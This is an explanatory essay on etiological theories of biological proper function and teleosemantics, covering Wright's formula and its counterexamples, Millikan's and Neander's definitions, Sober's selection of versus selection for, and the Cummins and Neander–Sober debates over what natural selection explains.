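# Proper functions and mental representation: how the past of a part settles what it is for

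## What does it mean to say that a part is for something?

Biologists, doctors and everyone else describe the parts of living things by what they are for. Eyes are for seeing, kidneys are for filtering blood, and the pineal gland, deep in the brain, is for secreting the hormone melatonin. Philosophers call what a part is for its *proper function*, to distinguish it from the other things the part happens to do. The most widely discussed theories of proper function are *etiological*, meaning that they define function by causal history. On these theories, a part is for whatever earlier parts of its kind did that explains why the part is there now. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander, David Papineau, Fred Dretske and other philosophers have extended the idea from bodies to minds. According to their theories, known as *teleosemantics*, what an inner state represents, and whether it represents correctly,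 depends on functions.

The standard example is the heart. William Harvey, the English physician who worked out the circulation of the blood, wrote in *On the Motion of the Heart and Blood* (1628) that the heart's chief function was to pump blood through the arteries to the extremities. Hearts also make a thudding noise and add weight to the chest, but nobody thinks that a heart is for thudding. A theory of function has to explain why pumping is a function of the heart and thudding is not.

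Philosophers mostly agree on what a theory of function should deliver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists three expectations: a function should differ from an accidental benefit, it should help explain something (on most views, why the part is there), and a part should be able to have a function it fails to perform. The entry calls these canonical in the current debate, though some philosophers reject one or another of them.

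### Functions and lucky effects

Being useful is not enough to make an effect a part's function. The heart's function is to pump blood, but its thudding is useful too, because a doctor with a stethoscope can hear a leaking valve, and the treatment that follows may save the patient's life. Noses likewise hold up glasses, and a great many people would be worse off if they didn't, but that is not what noses are for.

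The American philosopher Larry Wright, whose 1973 article "Functions" set the terms of the modern debate, pointed out that "functioned as" and "the function of" differ in meaning. Suppose a belt buckle stops a bullet and saves its wearer's life. The buckle *functioned as* a shield, but *the function of* the buckle was still to fasten a belt, not to stop bullets. Almost anything can function as almost anything else, given the right accident. A nose functions as a stand for glasses in the same sense.

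Looking back on twenty years of debate, Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, counted this attention to accidents as one of Wright's two real advances. Many earlier theories had defined a part's function as its contribution to some goal of the system containing it, such as survival. The buckle makes such a contribution, but only by accident. Wright required that the contribution explain why the thing is there, and Godfrey-Smith points out that a theory with this requirement no longer needs to refer to a goal.

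Accidental benefits also occur in nature, where they are harder to spot. Godfrey-Smith takes an example from the biologist Richard Levins. Many invertebrates develop faster in warmth and become smaller adults, apparently as an unavoidable result of their metabolism. Large size helps fruit flies avoid drying out. In one Middle Eastern population, the cool places are also the dry ones, so flies grow large where they need to be large. Around Puerto Rico, the dry places are the warm ones, so the same chemistry makes flies small where small size is dangerous. Godfrey-Smith says the Middle Eastern flies' chemistry is not *for* adjusting their size to the local humidity, because they would have had it anyway and it just happens to suit the place where they live.

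The philosopher Philip Kitcher used "function" more broadly. He described a screw that falls into a machine and by luck makes a connection that the designer overlooked but the machine needs in order to run. Kitcher was willing to say that the screw has the function of making that connection, because it meets a demand that the machine's overall design creates. Godfrey-Smith argues that, by the same reasoning, the flies' chemistry would have a function too. Intuitions about the screw differ, and they settle little by themselves. The reason to favor the stricter usage is that it separates two questions that are easy to confuse, namely what a part contributes now and why it is there at all.

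### Why the part is there

"To pump blood" is a sensible answer to the question of why people have hearts, but "to make a thudding noise" is not. Yet pumping is an effect of the heart, and effects come after their causes, so it is puzzling that pumping should explain why the heart is there. The biologist Ernst Mayr listed this apparent backwards causation among the reasons why talk of purpose remains controversial in biology, along with the suspicion that such talk attributes minds to things that have none.

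An artifact such as a buckle is for something because someone foresaw what it would do and made it for that reason. William Paley gave the same account of organs in *Natural Theology* (1802), arguing that a benevolent Creator designed them for their purposes. Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection made it possible to explain why organs suit their work without appealing to a designer.

In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) observes that the usual summaries of what natural selection requires come down to a combination of variation, heredity and differences in fitness, which means roughly differences in success at reproducing. W. W. Norton's *The Components of Natural Selection* gives a textbook illustration using beetles. Some beetles are brighter than others (variation), and offspring tend to resemble their parents in color (heredity). The brighter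 beetles taste bitter, and predators learn to leave them alone, so bright beetles more often survive and breed (differences in fitness). Over the generations, the proportion of bright beetles rises. The population changes because some of its members leave more descendants than others, without anyone intending it or any beetle changing its color.

Hearts fit the same pattern. Some ancestors of living animals had hearts that pumped blood better than others did. Those animals left more offspring, which inherited the better hearts. So pumping helps explain why there are hearts today. This explanation doesn't require later events to cause earlier ones, because the pumping it cites happened in ancestors. Their hearts also thudded, but as far as anyone knows, the thudding made no difference to who left offspring. Wright stated the underlying idea in a two-line formula, on which a part's function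 is the effect that the part is there because of. The etiological theories that followed have mostly tried to repair or narrow this formula.

This explanation refers both to hearts in general and to one heart in particular. A *trait type* is a kind of part, such as the human heart. A *trait token* is one instance of the type, such as the heart of a particular reader. A token heart lasts for one lifetime. It did not evolve, and nothing it does explains why it formed in the embryo. Selection works over generations, on traits that many individuals share. When biologists state the function of the heart, they are describing the type, and a token has that function because it is a heart.

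### Parts that fail

A part can have a function that it fails to perform. The mildest case, from Bence Nanay's *A Modal Theory of Function*, is a heart that skips a beat. It still has the function of pumping blood, but for that moment it fails to perform it. In a more serious case, a pineal gland may be so damaged that it is permanently unable to secrete melatonin. Doctors still call it a damaged pineal gland, meaning that its function is to secrete melatonin and it cannot do so.

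A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin is a problem for any theory that identifies a part's function with something the part does or can do. If a gland's function must be one of its present abilities, then this gland does not have the function of secreting melatonin, and so cannot be failing to perform it. We can solve the problem by distinguishing the type, pineal glands in general, from its tokens, the individual glands. Earlier glands of the type secreted melatonin, which helps explain why people have pineal glands. That history is the same whether or not this gland works, so a token can have a function it has never performed.

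Some philosophers doubt that biology needs an account of malfunction. Robert Cummins, who understood functions as contributions to what a larger system can do (*causal-role functions*), rejected the demand for one. Paul Davies and Arno Wouters later rejected it too, denying that malfunction is an important part of how biologists assign functions. Wouters wanted to free the study of biological function "from the yoke of the philosophy of mind". His complaint is historically fair, since several of the philosophers who have insisted most on malfunction were interested in the mind. Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that explaining mind and language is a legitimate aim in its own right, and that it requires an account of malfunction even if describing biologists' practice does not.

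### Representation and error

The need arises because minds make mistakes. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives an example. Out of the corner of your eye, you see some crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat slinking along. The *representation* is presumably some state of your brain. Its target here is the paper, and its *content* is what it represents, a cat. Content determines when a representation is correct, and this one would be correct if its target were a cat. Because the target is paper, this is *misrepresentation*, the use of a representation whose content does not fit the situation.

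Many philosophers regard the capacity for misrepresentation as essential to representation. A state that could not be wrong about cats would not be about cats in the way that a belief is. Instruments can also be wrong, which makes them useful models of representation. Dretske points out in *Experience as Representation* that a malfunctioning speedometer can represent a car as going 100 miles an hour even if nothing is going that fast. But a speedometer represents speed only because people built it and use it for that purpose. Nobody assigned meanings to the events in a brain, so their content needs a different explanation.

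The rings in a tree stump show the tree's age because each year of growth produces a ring, and smoke means fire because fire produces smoke. The simplest proposal about mental states is that they work the same way, so a mental state is about whatever causes it. But this kind of meaning leaves no room for falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that if smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire, then where there is smoke there really was a fire. Someone can think about a cat, however, when no cat is there.

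The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who pressed this problem in the 1980s, called the simplest version of the proposal the crude causal theory. It holds that a state R represents that a cat is present if and only if the cause of R is always the presence of a cat. If some blowing paper also sets off R, cats are no longer its only cause, so R does not represent that a cat is present. The cause of R has always been the presence of *a cat or some blowing paper*, so that must be its content. Since some blowing paper was present, the theory implies that R was true when it seemed to be a mistake.

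Every further would-be error likewise widens the content just enough that it no longer counts as an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a version of the example in which the mistake is caused by a small fox, and the content becomes *a cat or a small fox*. Fodor called this the disjunction problem because the unwanted contents all contain an "or".

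An obvious repair is to count only what causes R in normal conditions, with good light, a short distance and a sober observer. In those conditions, the observer does not mistake paper for a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories describes this repair as promising but insufficient. Even in perfect light, a cat causes R by way of an image on the retina, so the theory must still explain why R is about cats and not retinal images. If only cats in good light cause R in normal conditions, it must also explain why R's content isn't *a cat in good light*. Finally, the theory needs an account of which conditions are normal. Defining them as the conditions in which R is correct would assume what the theory set out to explain.

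### From failing to being wrong

Teleosemantics starts from a likeness between the mistaken perception and the damaged gland. The crude causal theory went wrong because it counted whatever actually caused a representation as part of its content. But a part keeps its function even when it fails to perform it, so a heart that only quivers still has the function of pumping. Likewise, if the function of a representation, or of the mechanisms that make and use it, has to do with cats, that function stays the same when a piece of paper sets the representation off. Teleosemantics therefore tries to derive the difference between correct and incorrect representation from the difference between working and failing. Its defenders share this first step, but disagree about which functions matter and how these fix a particular content.

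This step does not imply that every false perception is a sign of a defect. Someone with excellent eyes can mistake paper for a cat at dusk. A healthy part can fail to do what it is for because the circumstances are wrong, as lungs do under water. The word *malfunction* is best kept for defective parts, while teleosemantics needs the broader idea of a part not performing its function, whatever the reason.

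A theory of mental representation also needs functions that do not come from anyone's intentions. If brain states got their functions the way speedometers do, from what someone meant them to do, the theory would be explaining thought by appeal to more thought. Natural selection can supply the functions the theory needs because it works without intentions.

Writers in this field often call functions and contents "normative", by which they mean only that failure is possible. A gland can malfunction, and a belief can be false. The word does not imply that anyone ought to do anything. For example, saying that a mosquito's mouthparts have the function of piercing skin does not imply that anyone ought to be bitten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mental content notes that teleosemanticists place these norms on the "is" side of David Hume's divide between what is and what ought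 to be. They treat the falsity of a belief, like the failure of a gland, as a matter of fact, so they are not trying to derive an "ought" from an "is".

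## How can a part's history settle what it is for?

Teleosemantics needs functions that a part can fail to perform and that do not depend on anyone's intentions. Larry Wright's 1973 formula was the first developed attempt by a philosopher to define functions by causal history, although some biologists had already expressed the idea, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The formula was too permissive, but it is still the best place to start because the ways it goes wrong explain why Ruth Millikan's later definition refers to copying and Karen Neander's to natural selection.

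### Wright's formula

In "Functions", Wright proposed that "the function of X is Z" means two things:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

The line with "because" separates the heart's pumping from its thudding. Wright added the line about consequences to deal with cases like oxygen in the blood. Without such a case the line can look redundant, since it is hard to see how X could be there because it does Z unless Z resulted from X's presence. Oxygen combines readily with hemoglobin, the protein that carries it in red blood cells, and without hemoglobin blood would hold only a few percent as much oxygen. So oxygen is there because it combines with hemoglobin, but it is for releasing energy from food in the body's cells, not for combining with hemoglobin.

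The consequence clause correctly rules out combining with hemoglobin as the function of oxygen in the blood. That combining is how so much oxygen gets into the blood, so it isn't a consequence of the oxygen's being there. The release of energy is a consequence, and it also satisfies the "because" clause, since animals have lungs and hemoglobin, and so have oxygen in their blood, because oxygen releases energy.

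Wright wanted a single formula for organs and artifacts, one that would suit a creationist's claims about organs as well as an evolutionary biologist's. He therefore meant "does" to be tenseless, covering what X did, does or will do. A new kind of can opener is in the kitchen because of what its designer expected it to do, whereas a heart is in the chest because of what earlier hearts did. Wright called any history in which a thing is there because of its own effect a *consequence etiology*.

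The consequence clause seems to conflict with one of Wright's own examples. He held that the button on a car's dashboard has the function of activating the windshield washer even if it left the factory defective and nobody ever repairs it. But activating the washer is then not a consequence of that button's being there, so under the formula the button seems to lack that function.

Philosophers disagreed about whether to give up Wright's formula or his judgment about the button. Christopher Boorse (1976), in *Wright on Functions*, dismissed the judgment as a "curious ruling". Grim (1977), in *Further Notes on Functions*, thought Wright was right about the button and offered more examples. A light switch is still for turning on the light, even if an electrician has wired it wrongly and it never does. A crab's claws are still for warding off aggressors, even if it lives alone in an aquarium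 and will never meet one. A deaf cat's ears are still for hearing. These examples are persuasive, and they support Wright's judgment about the button against his formula.

One repair is to apply the formula to types, because washer buttons in general activate washers even if this token doesn't. But this doesn't help with a second group of cases, in which something does what the formula requires and still has no function.

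### Things that stay because of what they do

Boorse described several such cases. In one, a scientist builds a laser and connects it by a rubber hose to a supply of chlorine gas. The hose springs a leak, and the scientist notices but passes out from breathing the gas before mending it. Gas escapes as a consequence of the leak, and the leak is still there because it lets gas escape, since otherwise the scientist would have fixed it. By Wright's formula, the function of the leak is to release the gas.

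Boorse's other cases work the same way. A hornet buzzing in a woodshed frightens a farmer so much that he never goes in to kill it. The fright results from the hornet's presence, and the hornet remains because it causes the fright. In another case, a man's obesity discourages him from exercising, which keeps him obese, but nobody would say that his obesity is for preventing exercise. Grim published similar examples in 1974 and reports that Wright seemed to recognize their force.

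Godfrey-Smith adapts the point to a case without people or animals. A small rock in a stream is holding up a larger one. If it weren't, the current would carry the small rock away. The small rock is there because it holds up the larger one, but holding up rocks is not what it is for.

In each case, the thing persists because one of its effects blocks whatever would have removed it. Reading "X is there" as referring only to how X originated would exclude the leak, because the hose didn't split in order to let out gas. But that reading would also leave out some of the history that etiological theorists care about, because natural selection preserves useful parts as well as spreading new ones.

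Wright eventually accepted that the formula needed changing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample that he conceded in 2010. A man grips a pole that turns out to carry an electric current, and the current prevents him from letting go. His grip persists because it lets electricity run through him, so the original formula implies that this is the function of his grip. Wright amended the formula to require a *virtue etiology*, a history in which the effect that explains why the thing is there is also a virtue of some kind. Where functions come from natural selection, he took a virtue to be an adaptive effect.

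The amendment rules out the pole, because electrocution does not benefit the man, and it also rules out the leak, the obesity and the rock. The hornet is a harder case, because frightening the farmer greatly benefits the hornet. If "adaptive" means "beneficial on this occasion", the fright still counts as a function. If it means "of a kind that natural selection has favored in hornets", the definition already relies on selection and might as well mention it directly.

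By the time he wrote the epilogue to *Functions: Selection and Mechanisms*, Wright himself had come to think that an explanation is genuinely teleological only if an agent's values or competencies are integral to it, according to Paul Davies's 2014 review of the collection. Whatever its merits as an account of purpose, this proposal is little use to teleosemantics. Values presumably are states of mind or depend on them, and a theory that explains minds by functions cannot then explain functions by what agents value.

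### Millikan's definition by copying

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, denied that her account overlapped with Wright's at all. They disagreed about the word "because". In his 1976 book *Teleological Explanations*, Wright said that "X is there because it does Z" is not shorthand for "X is there because things like X have done Z in the past". Millikan objected that he never explained how a truth about what hearts do now could cause hearts to be here now. In her own definition, the "because" is historical, meaning that a later item exists as a result of what earlier items did.

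The full definition takes up two chapters of her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. The short form of 1989 is easier to follow. Roughly, an item has the proper function of doing F if it meets three conditions:

- It is a copy of an earlier item, or a copy of a copy.
- The earlier items actually did F, partly because of the features that the copying passed on.
- The item exists because those earlier items did F.

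Millikan allows one alternative route, by which a new item gets a *derived proper function* from the function of the mechanism that produced it.

In the 1984 book, one thing is a copy, or *reproduction*, of another if it shares some feature with the original and would have differed in that feature had the original differed. A photocopy counts because a different letter on the original would have produced a different letter on the copy.

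A child's kidney fails the test for being a copy of its mother's kidney, since a scar on the mother's kidney doesn't reappear in the child. But the child's genes pass, because a different sequence in the parent would usually have produced a different sequence in the child. Millikan therefore treats organs such as kidneys as related indirectly, through the copied genes that build them. A kidney's function is whatever earlier kidneys did that helped those genes to spread.

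The genes that built a person's kidneys are copies of genes that built kidneys in that person's ancestors. The ancestors' kidneys could filter waste out of the blood because they contained a dense mass of tiny filters, a structure the genes passed on. Clean blood helped the ancestors survive and reproduce, so the person has these genes and kidneys partly because earlier kidneys filtered blood. Filtering blood is therefore a proper function of the person's kidneys. Kidneys also produce stones, but this is not a function because it does not help explain why anyone has kidneys.

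The 1984 definition also includes a comparison that the short form omits. The feature must have correlated with doing F across a group that included some items without the feature, and this correlation must help explain why the later item exists. Kidneys take up space in the abdomen, for example, but so would any lump of tissue that size. Their structure let them filter, which a lump without it could not do.

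Boorse's leak and Godfrey-Smith's rock are no longer a problem. Each is there because of something it does itself, and neither is a copy of an earlier leak or rock that did the same. Godfrey-Smith notes that Millikan avoids the case of the rock by restricting which items can have functions. Hornets, however, do descend from other hornets. Buzzing may well have the function of warning off large animals, if it did that for the hornet's ancestors and so helped the genes responsible for it to spread. The farmer's fear on this occasion doesn't affect whether buzzing has that function.

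The definition also covers parts that have never worked. Millikan argues that a useless kidney is still a kidney because of the genes it came from, so it keeps its function just as a damaged pineal gland does. Resemblance to working examples is neither enough nor necessary. Driftwood may look just like an oar without being one, and scratches that a glacier happened to leave in the shape of the word "green" would not be a word. Something can also be a can opener even if its completely new design looks like no earlier one and it fails to open anything.

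### Neander's definition by selection

Neander included natural selection in her definition of proper function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her 1991 version for physiology. Under this definition, a proper function of a part is whatever earlier parts of its type did that contributed to the *inclusive fitness* of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favor the *genotype* that the part expresses.

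A genotype is an organism's genetic makeup, or the relevant portion of it. A part expresses the genotype that leads to its development. Inclusive fitness is, roughly, success in passing on genes through relatives as well as through one's own offspring. A ground squirrel's alarm call endangers the caller but protects relatives that carry many of the same genes. Neander's wording allows the squirrel's voice to have the function of warning those relatives.

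By Neander's definition, the same left kidney has the function of filtering blood because of what earlier kidneys did. They filtered blood, which helped the person's ancestors survive and reproduce and caused selection to favor genotypes that built better kidneys. Neander wrote "a/the proper function" because a part can have several. Kidneys also release erythropoietin, a hormone that prompts bone marrow to make red blood cells, and if selection favored kidneys partly for doing that, it is another of their functions.

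Neander's definition requires both a contribution to fitness and a role in causing selection, because a part can contribute to fitness without causing selection. If every animal in a population has kidneys that filter equally well, filtering keeps them all alive and so contributes to their fitness. But it gives none of them an advantage over the rest, so it cannot cause selection to favor one genotype over another. For filtering to count as the kidneys' function, the definition requires a time when kidneys differed in how well they filtered and that difference caused selection.

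The definition refers to parts "of X's type", so it needs a way to sort parts into types without relying on their functions, and some critics have argued that it lacks one. Neither definition states how far back in a lineage to look, so other etiological theorists have proposed counting only recent selection.

The two definitions agree about kidneys but differ in scope. Neander's 1991 definition is about the parts of organisms, while Millikan meant hers to cover artifacts, customs, words and learned behavior as well. On her account, the handshake can have a proper function without a genotype for handshakes, because people copy it from one another and keep doing so partly because it has worked as a greeting. This breadth matters for a theory of mind because people are not born with most of their concepts. But "exists because earlier items did F" covers many different processes, and it is easier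 to tell whether natural selection has occurred than whether any of these processes has.

### Selection of and selection for

An organism inherits many features together, and selection that spreads one of them spreads the others too. Hearts that thud became more common along with hearts that pump, so a definition of function based on selection has to exclude thudding from the heart's functions.

Elliott Sober, an American philosopher of biology, illustrated the necessary distinction with a child's toy in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). The toy is a closed cylinder that contains balls of different sizes. Several levels divide it, each with smaller holes than the one above. When a child shakes the toy, the balls fall through the holes they fit, and only the smallest reach the bottom. All the balls of a given size happen to be the same color, and the smallest are green. The toy therefore sorts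 the balls by color as well as by size, and someone who saw only the result could describe it either way.

But the color of the balls didn't affect how far they fell. Small red balls would also have reached the bottom, and large green ones would have stuck near the top. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* green balls, because those were the balls that reached the bottom, but selection *for* smallness, because their size let them through.

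Etiological theories define a trait's functions as the effects it was selected for. A trait is selected for an effect only if that effect helped to cause the selection. Hearts that thud were selected, but they were selected for pumping, so only pumping is a function of the heart. Neander's definition includes this restriction by requiring that the effect *caused* selection to favor the genotype. Millikan's includes it by requiring that the item exist because of what earlier items did.

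The test used on the toy, changing one feature while holding the other fixed to see whether the outcome changes, also works well for hearts. A silent heart that pumped normally would have kept its owner alive, and a noisy one that didn't pump would not. The test is less helpful when one effect leads to another. Filtering the blood removes toxins, and removing toxins keeps the animal alive. All of these effects helped cause the selection of kidneys, so we can't tell which one is the function by asking what kidneys were selected for. This hardly matters for kidneys, but it matters a great deal when functions are supposed to determine the content of a representation.

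### How Harvey knew

Wright, Boorse and Ernest Nagel all objected to definitions of function that refer to evolution, using arguments like this one. William Harvey knew that the heart was for pumping blood, but he died in 1657, two centuries before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. If "the function of the heart is to pump blood" simply means that natural selection favored hearts for pumping, then Harvey either had a view about natural selection or did not understand his own claim, and neither seems credible.

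A related objection is that if natural selection were part of the meaning of "function", William Paley's belief that a Creator gave organs their functions would be self-contradictory. Darwin's supporters could then have refuted Paley from the definition of the word alone, but they needed evidence.

Millikan replies that the objection mistakes her theoretical definition for a descriptive one. A *descriptive* definition states what people go by when they apply a word, while a *theoretical* definition states what the thing the word refers to really is. "Water is H2O" is a theoretical definition, and people recognized water long before anyone knew its chemical composition. Consumption, another of Millikan's examples, turned out to be several respiratory diseases, chiefly tuberculosis, which is caused by a bacterium. A doctor in Harvey's time could correctly say that a patient had consumption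 without knowing that bacteria existed.

In the same way, Harvey could know what the heart was for without knowing what gives the heart a function. He examined its valves and worked out that it moves far more blood in an hour than the body could make from food. Millikan thinks that such facts about what hearts do and how they are built are excellent evidence of function, because nothing so intricate and well suited to keeping an animal alive turns up without the right kind of history. She compares them to the redness of litmus paper, which reliably indicates acid but is not what makes a substance acidic. The objection about religion fails for the same reason. Paley was wrong about what gives organs their functions, but his belief was no more a contradiction in terms than the mistaken belief that water is an element.

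A theoretical definition also changes which counterexamples matter. Chemists do not test "water is H2O" by asking what people would call an imaginary liquid, and Millikan similarly sets aside invented cases, such as a perfect copy of a person that forms by accident. But Boorse's leaking hose could occur in any laboratory, so to answer him she also needs the requirement of copying.

Millikan acknowledges the risk that "function" covers two or more different things, just as chemists found that "jade" covers two quite different minerals. She maintains that in practice it does not, at least when people speak of *the function of* a thing. Someone explaining the water cycle may say that the function of clouds in it is to produce rain. In her view, clouds only *function as* rain producers and are not for anything. But scientists also commonly use "function" in the cloud sense, so Millikan has to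 show that her notion is more useful for her purposes. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, say that the test of her definition is how well her account of mind and language explains things. If that account failed, the definition would lose much of its support, even if it correctly identified the functions of organs such as kidneys.

Neander answered the objection about Harvey by changing whose meaning was in question, while keeping to *conceptual analysis*, the attempt to state what people mean by a term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she based her proposal on how biologists assign functions, made more precise by the theories they take for granted. Present-day biologists take natural selection for granted, so Harvey's use of "function" doesn't show what they mean by it. Similarly, ancient astronomers counted the sun as a planet, but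 that is no objection to the modern definition of "planet". Millikan calls conceptual analysis "a confused program", but she praised a manuscript of Neander's as a brilliant defense of the etiological account within that tradition.

Neander's reply is more vulnerable than Millikan's to evidence about how biologists work. A physiologist usually discovers what a gland is for by removing it, stimulating it or measuring what it secretes, and may never think about its ancestry. Neander can answer that how biologists discover functions differs from what they mean by "function". That is fair, but the less often biologists consider history in their work, the harder it is to show that they mean something historical. Millikan's reply avoids this problem because she makes no claim about what biologists have in mind.

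A theoretical definition of function is enough for teleosemantics. Its proponents usually make the same kind of claim about content as Millikan makes about functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bill, who thinks that Mavis knows that today is Tuesday. Bill is not thinking about the functions of anything in Mavis's head, and he may never have heard of such functions. Teleosemantics is a theory about what makes Bill's thought true, and he can have the thought without knowing the theory.

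## How can an effect explain why its own cause is there?

A heart has to exist before it can pump anything, so its own pumping can't explain why it is there. Etiological theories instead explain its presence by the pumping that earlier hearts did.

Garson, a philosopher of biology, gives the same answer using zebras. Biologists often say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. On the leading theory, tsetse flies avoid landing on striped surfaces, though nobody fully understands why. A foal is born with its stripes, before they have deterred any flies. But in the past, striped zebras deterred flies and left more offspring than stripeless ones did, and their offspring inherited the stripes. Every cause here comes before its effect. The explanation only sounds backwards because "stripes" refers both to the stripes that deterred flies in the past and to the stripes that zebras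 have now.

Garson thinks the flies are part of the reason why there are any striped zebras today. He doesn't claim that they explain why all zebras have stripes, because selection sometimes keeps a useful trait rare. In the ruff, a wading bird, about 1% of males look like females, and Garson thinks their unusual features still have functions.

### From 1% to 99%

A small calculation shows what an effect can explain and what it leaves out. Suppose 1% of a large population of zebras have stripes and the rest are plain, and offspring always inherit their parents' kind of coat. Striped zebras leave 5% more offspring on average than plain ones because flies bother them less. The numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores chance and changes in the environment.

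If p is the striped proportion in one generation, the proportion in the next is

p′ = 1.05p / (1.05p + (1 − p))

The odds, meaning the ratio of striped zebras to plain ones, are easier to follow because they are multiplied by 1.05 each generation. They start at 1 to 99 and must reach 99 to 1 for 99% of zebras to be striped, an increase by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. Dividing the logarithm of 9,801 by the logarithm of 1.05 gives about 188.4, so stripes pass 99% in generation 189. They reach about 10% after 50 generations, 57% after 100 and 94% after 150.

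If stripes did not deter flies, or flies did not affect breeding, stripes would stay at 1%. The effect stripes have on flies therefore explains the whole rise from 1% to 99%, without any backwards causation.

But the calculation begins with some striped zebras already there. The effect of stripes on flies can't explain how the first striped zebra got its stripes, because no stripes had yet deterred any flies. Individual zebras also don't change their coats. Each has the kind its parents had, and only the numbers of the two kinds change. Critics of etiological theories have based an objection on each of these facts.

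### Cummins's objection

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, denied that the function of a natural part ever explains why the part is present. He made an exception for artifacts. The upright of a sundial is there because it casts a shadow, in the sense that someone wanted a shadow and put it there. Suppose the upright turns out to be a fragment of a ruined building that fell onto a mosaic, and that local people have told the time by it for centuries. Indicating the time may now be its function, but that is not why it is there. Cummins thought hearts and chlorophyll are like the fallen stone in this respect, since no agent put them where they are.

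He suspected that philosophers had confused evidence with explanation. If a plant is photosynthesizing, we can infer that it contains chlorophyll, just as we can work out the height of a building from the length of its shadow. But the shadow does not explain why the building is that tall.

Cummins argued that using natural selection to explain why a part is there by what it does misunderstands evolution. His example was the contractile vacuole, a chamber with which single-celled organisms called protozoans expel excess water. Without it, those in fresh water would burst. Whether a protozoan has a vacuole depends on the genetic plan it inherits, and only mutation changes such plans. If a plan is a good one, more organisms inherit it, but their success does not change what the plan specifies. In Cummins's words, "natural selection cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set". What the vacuole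 does may therefore help explain why there are protozoans with vacuoles, but not why those protozoans have them.

Cummins added that some marine protozoans also have contractile vacuoles, although their problem is too little water rather than too much. He argued that the vacuole's presence almost certainly has the same explanation in both groups, so that explanation cannot depend on what the vacuole does. This conclusion does not follow. If both groups inherited the vacuole from an ancestor that needed to expel water, then what it did for that ancestor helps explain its presence in both, including the group that no longer needs it.

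McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, accepted that what a particular vacuole does had no part in producing that vacuole. He replied that earlier vacuoles had done the same thing, and that this helped determine which genetic plans survived for later protozoans to inherit. The activity of those earlier vacuoles is therefore part of this vacuole's causal history. McClamrock conceded that functions do not influence which mutations occur, so selection never completely explains anything. But an incomplete cause is still a cause, so his reply succeeds against Cummins's claim that function is "causally irrelevant".

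Cummins renewed the attack in his 2002 paper *Neo-teleology*. He used the term for the doctrine that we have hearts because of what hearts are for, and that natural selection explains how, since traits spread because of their functions. He held that this doctrine trivializes natural selection.

The charge has some force because selection mostly works on differences of degree. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, point out that Darwin's step-by-step account of the eye assumes that the simpler precursors all worked, and that each gave way to something slightly more efficient. If all the competing eyes were for seeing, that function cannot explain why one of them won. The same is true of hearts. Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, illustrates the selected-effects theory with a population whose hearts outdid another's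 less efficient "proto-hearts", which also pumped.

Etiological theorists should accept this correction. A variant spreads because it does something *better* than its rivals, and there was probably never a single contest between animals with hearts and otherwise similar animals without them. But pumping is still part of the explanation, since hearts have their present design because earlier versions of it pumped better than the alternatives. Neander's definition already accounts for this, since it requires that parts once differed in how well they did their work.

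### Sober against Neander

Cummins had distinguished between explaining why there are protozoans with vacuoles and explaining why those protozoans have vacuoles. Elliott Sober developed the distinction in *The Nature of Selection*. If a classroom admits only children who read at third-grade level, the rule explains why everybody in the room can read that well, but not why Sam, one of those children, can. To explain that, we would have to ask about Sam's lessons. Sober held that natural selection can likewise explain why a population consists of striped zebras, but that only inheritance and development explain why a given zebra is striped. Pust (2001), in *Natural Selection Explanation and Origin Essentialism*, named this the Negative View and its denial the Positive View.

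Neander defended the Positive View from 1988 onwards. She objected that Sober had treated selection as a sieve, which only removes things, and had considered only one round of it. Complex organs result from *cumulative selection*, in which one small improvement spreads before the next arises. Suppose there are 100,000 zebras, and a second mutation would improve the stripes produced by the first. The second mutation can improve stripes in only 1,000 animals while 1% have them, but in 99,000 once 99% do. By spreading the first mutation, selection has made the combination about 99 times as likely to arise in any one generation. Selection therefore helps explain how complex traits come to exist, and Neander concluded that it also helps explain why individuals have them.

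She was right that selection helps create complex traits, but the Negative View is compatible with that. On the view as Birch (2012) sets it out in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, selection explains how types of trait originate and spread, but not why a particular individual has a particular trait.

Sober's 1995 reply to Neander concentrated on that denial. His sweet tooth, he wrote, explains why he has a dessert in front of him, but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream. In the same way, the success of a zebra's ancestors might explain why the zebra exists without explaining why it is striped rather than plain. Sober argued for this by imagining that flies had preferred stripes, so that selection went the other way. This zebra's striped parents might then have died before breeding, and it would never have existed, or they might have bred anyway, and it would have been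 striped. It would not have been plain in either case, so selection makes no difference to which coat it has.

The argument assumes that this zebra could not have had different parents, an assumption called *origin essentialism*, which Mohan Matthen challenged in 1999. If selection had gone differently, the zebra's mother might have mated with a plain male and had a plain foal. If that foal would have been the same individual as her actual, striped one, selection made a difference to its coat.

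Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, argues that supporters of the Positive View need to justify treating the two foals as the same individual, as much as their opponents need to justify treating them as different. When we talk about what might have happened to someone, we ordinarily rely on a shared past. A runner who failed to finish a half-marathon can say "I might have finished if I had trained harder", because the imagined finisher and the actual runner were one person before the training began. The two foals have no shared past, since the histories that produced them divided before either existed. According to Helgeson, supporters of the Positive View have at most hinted at what would make them the same.

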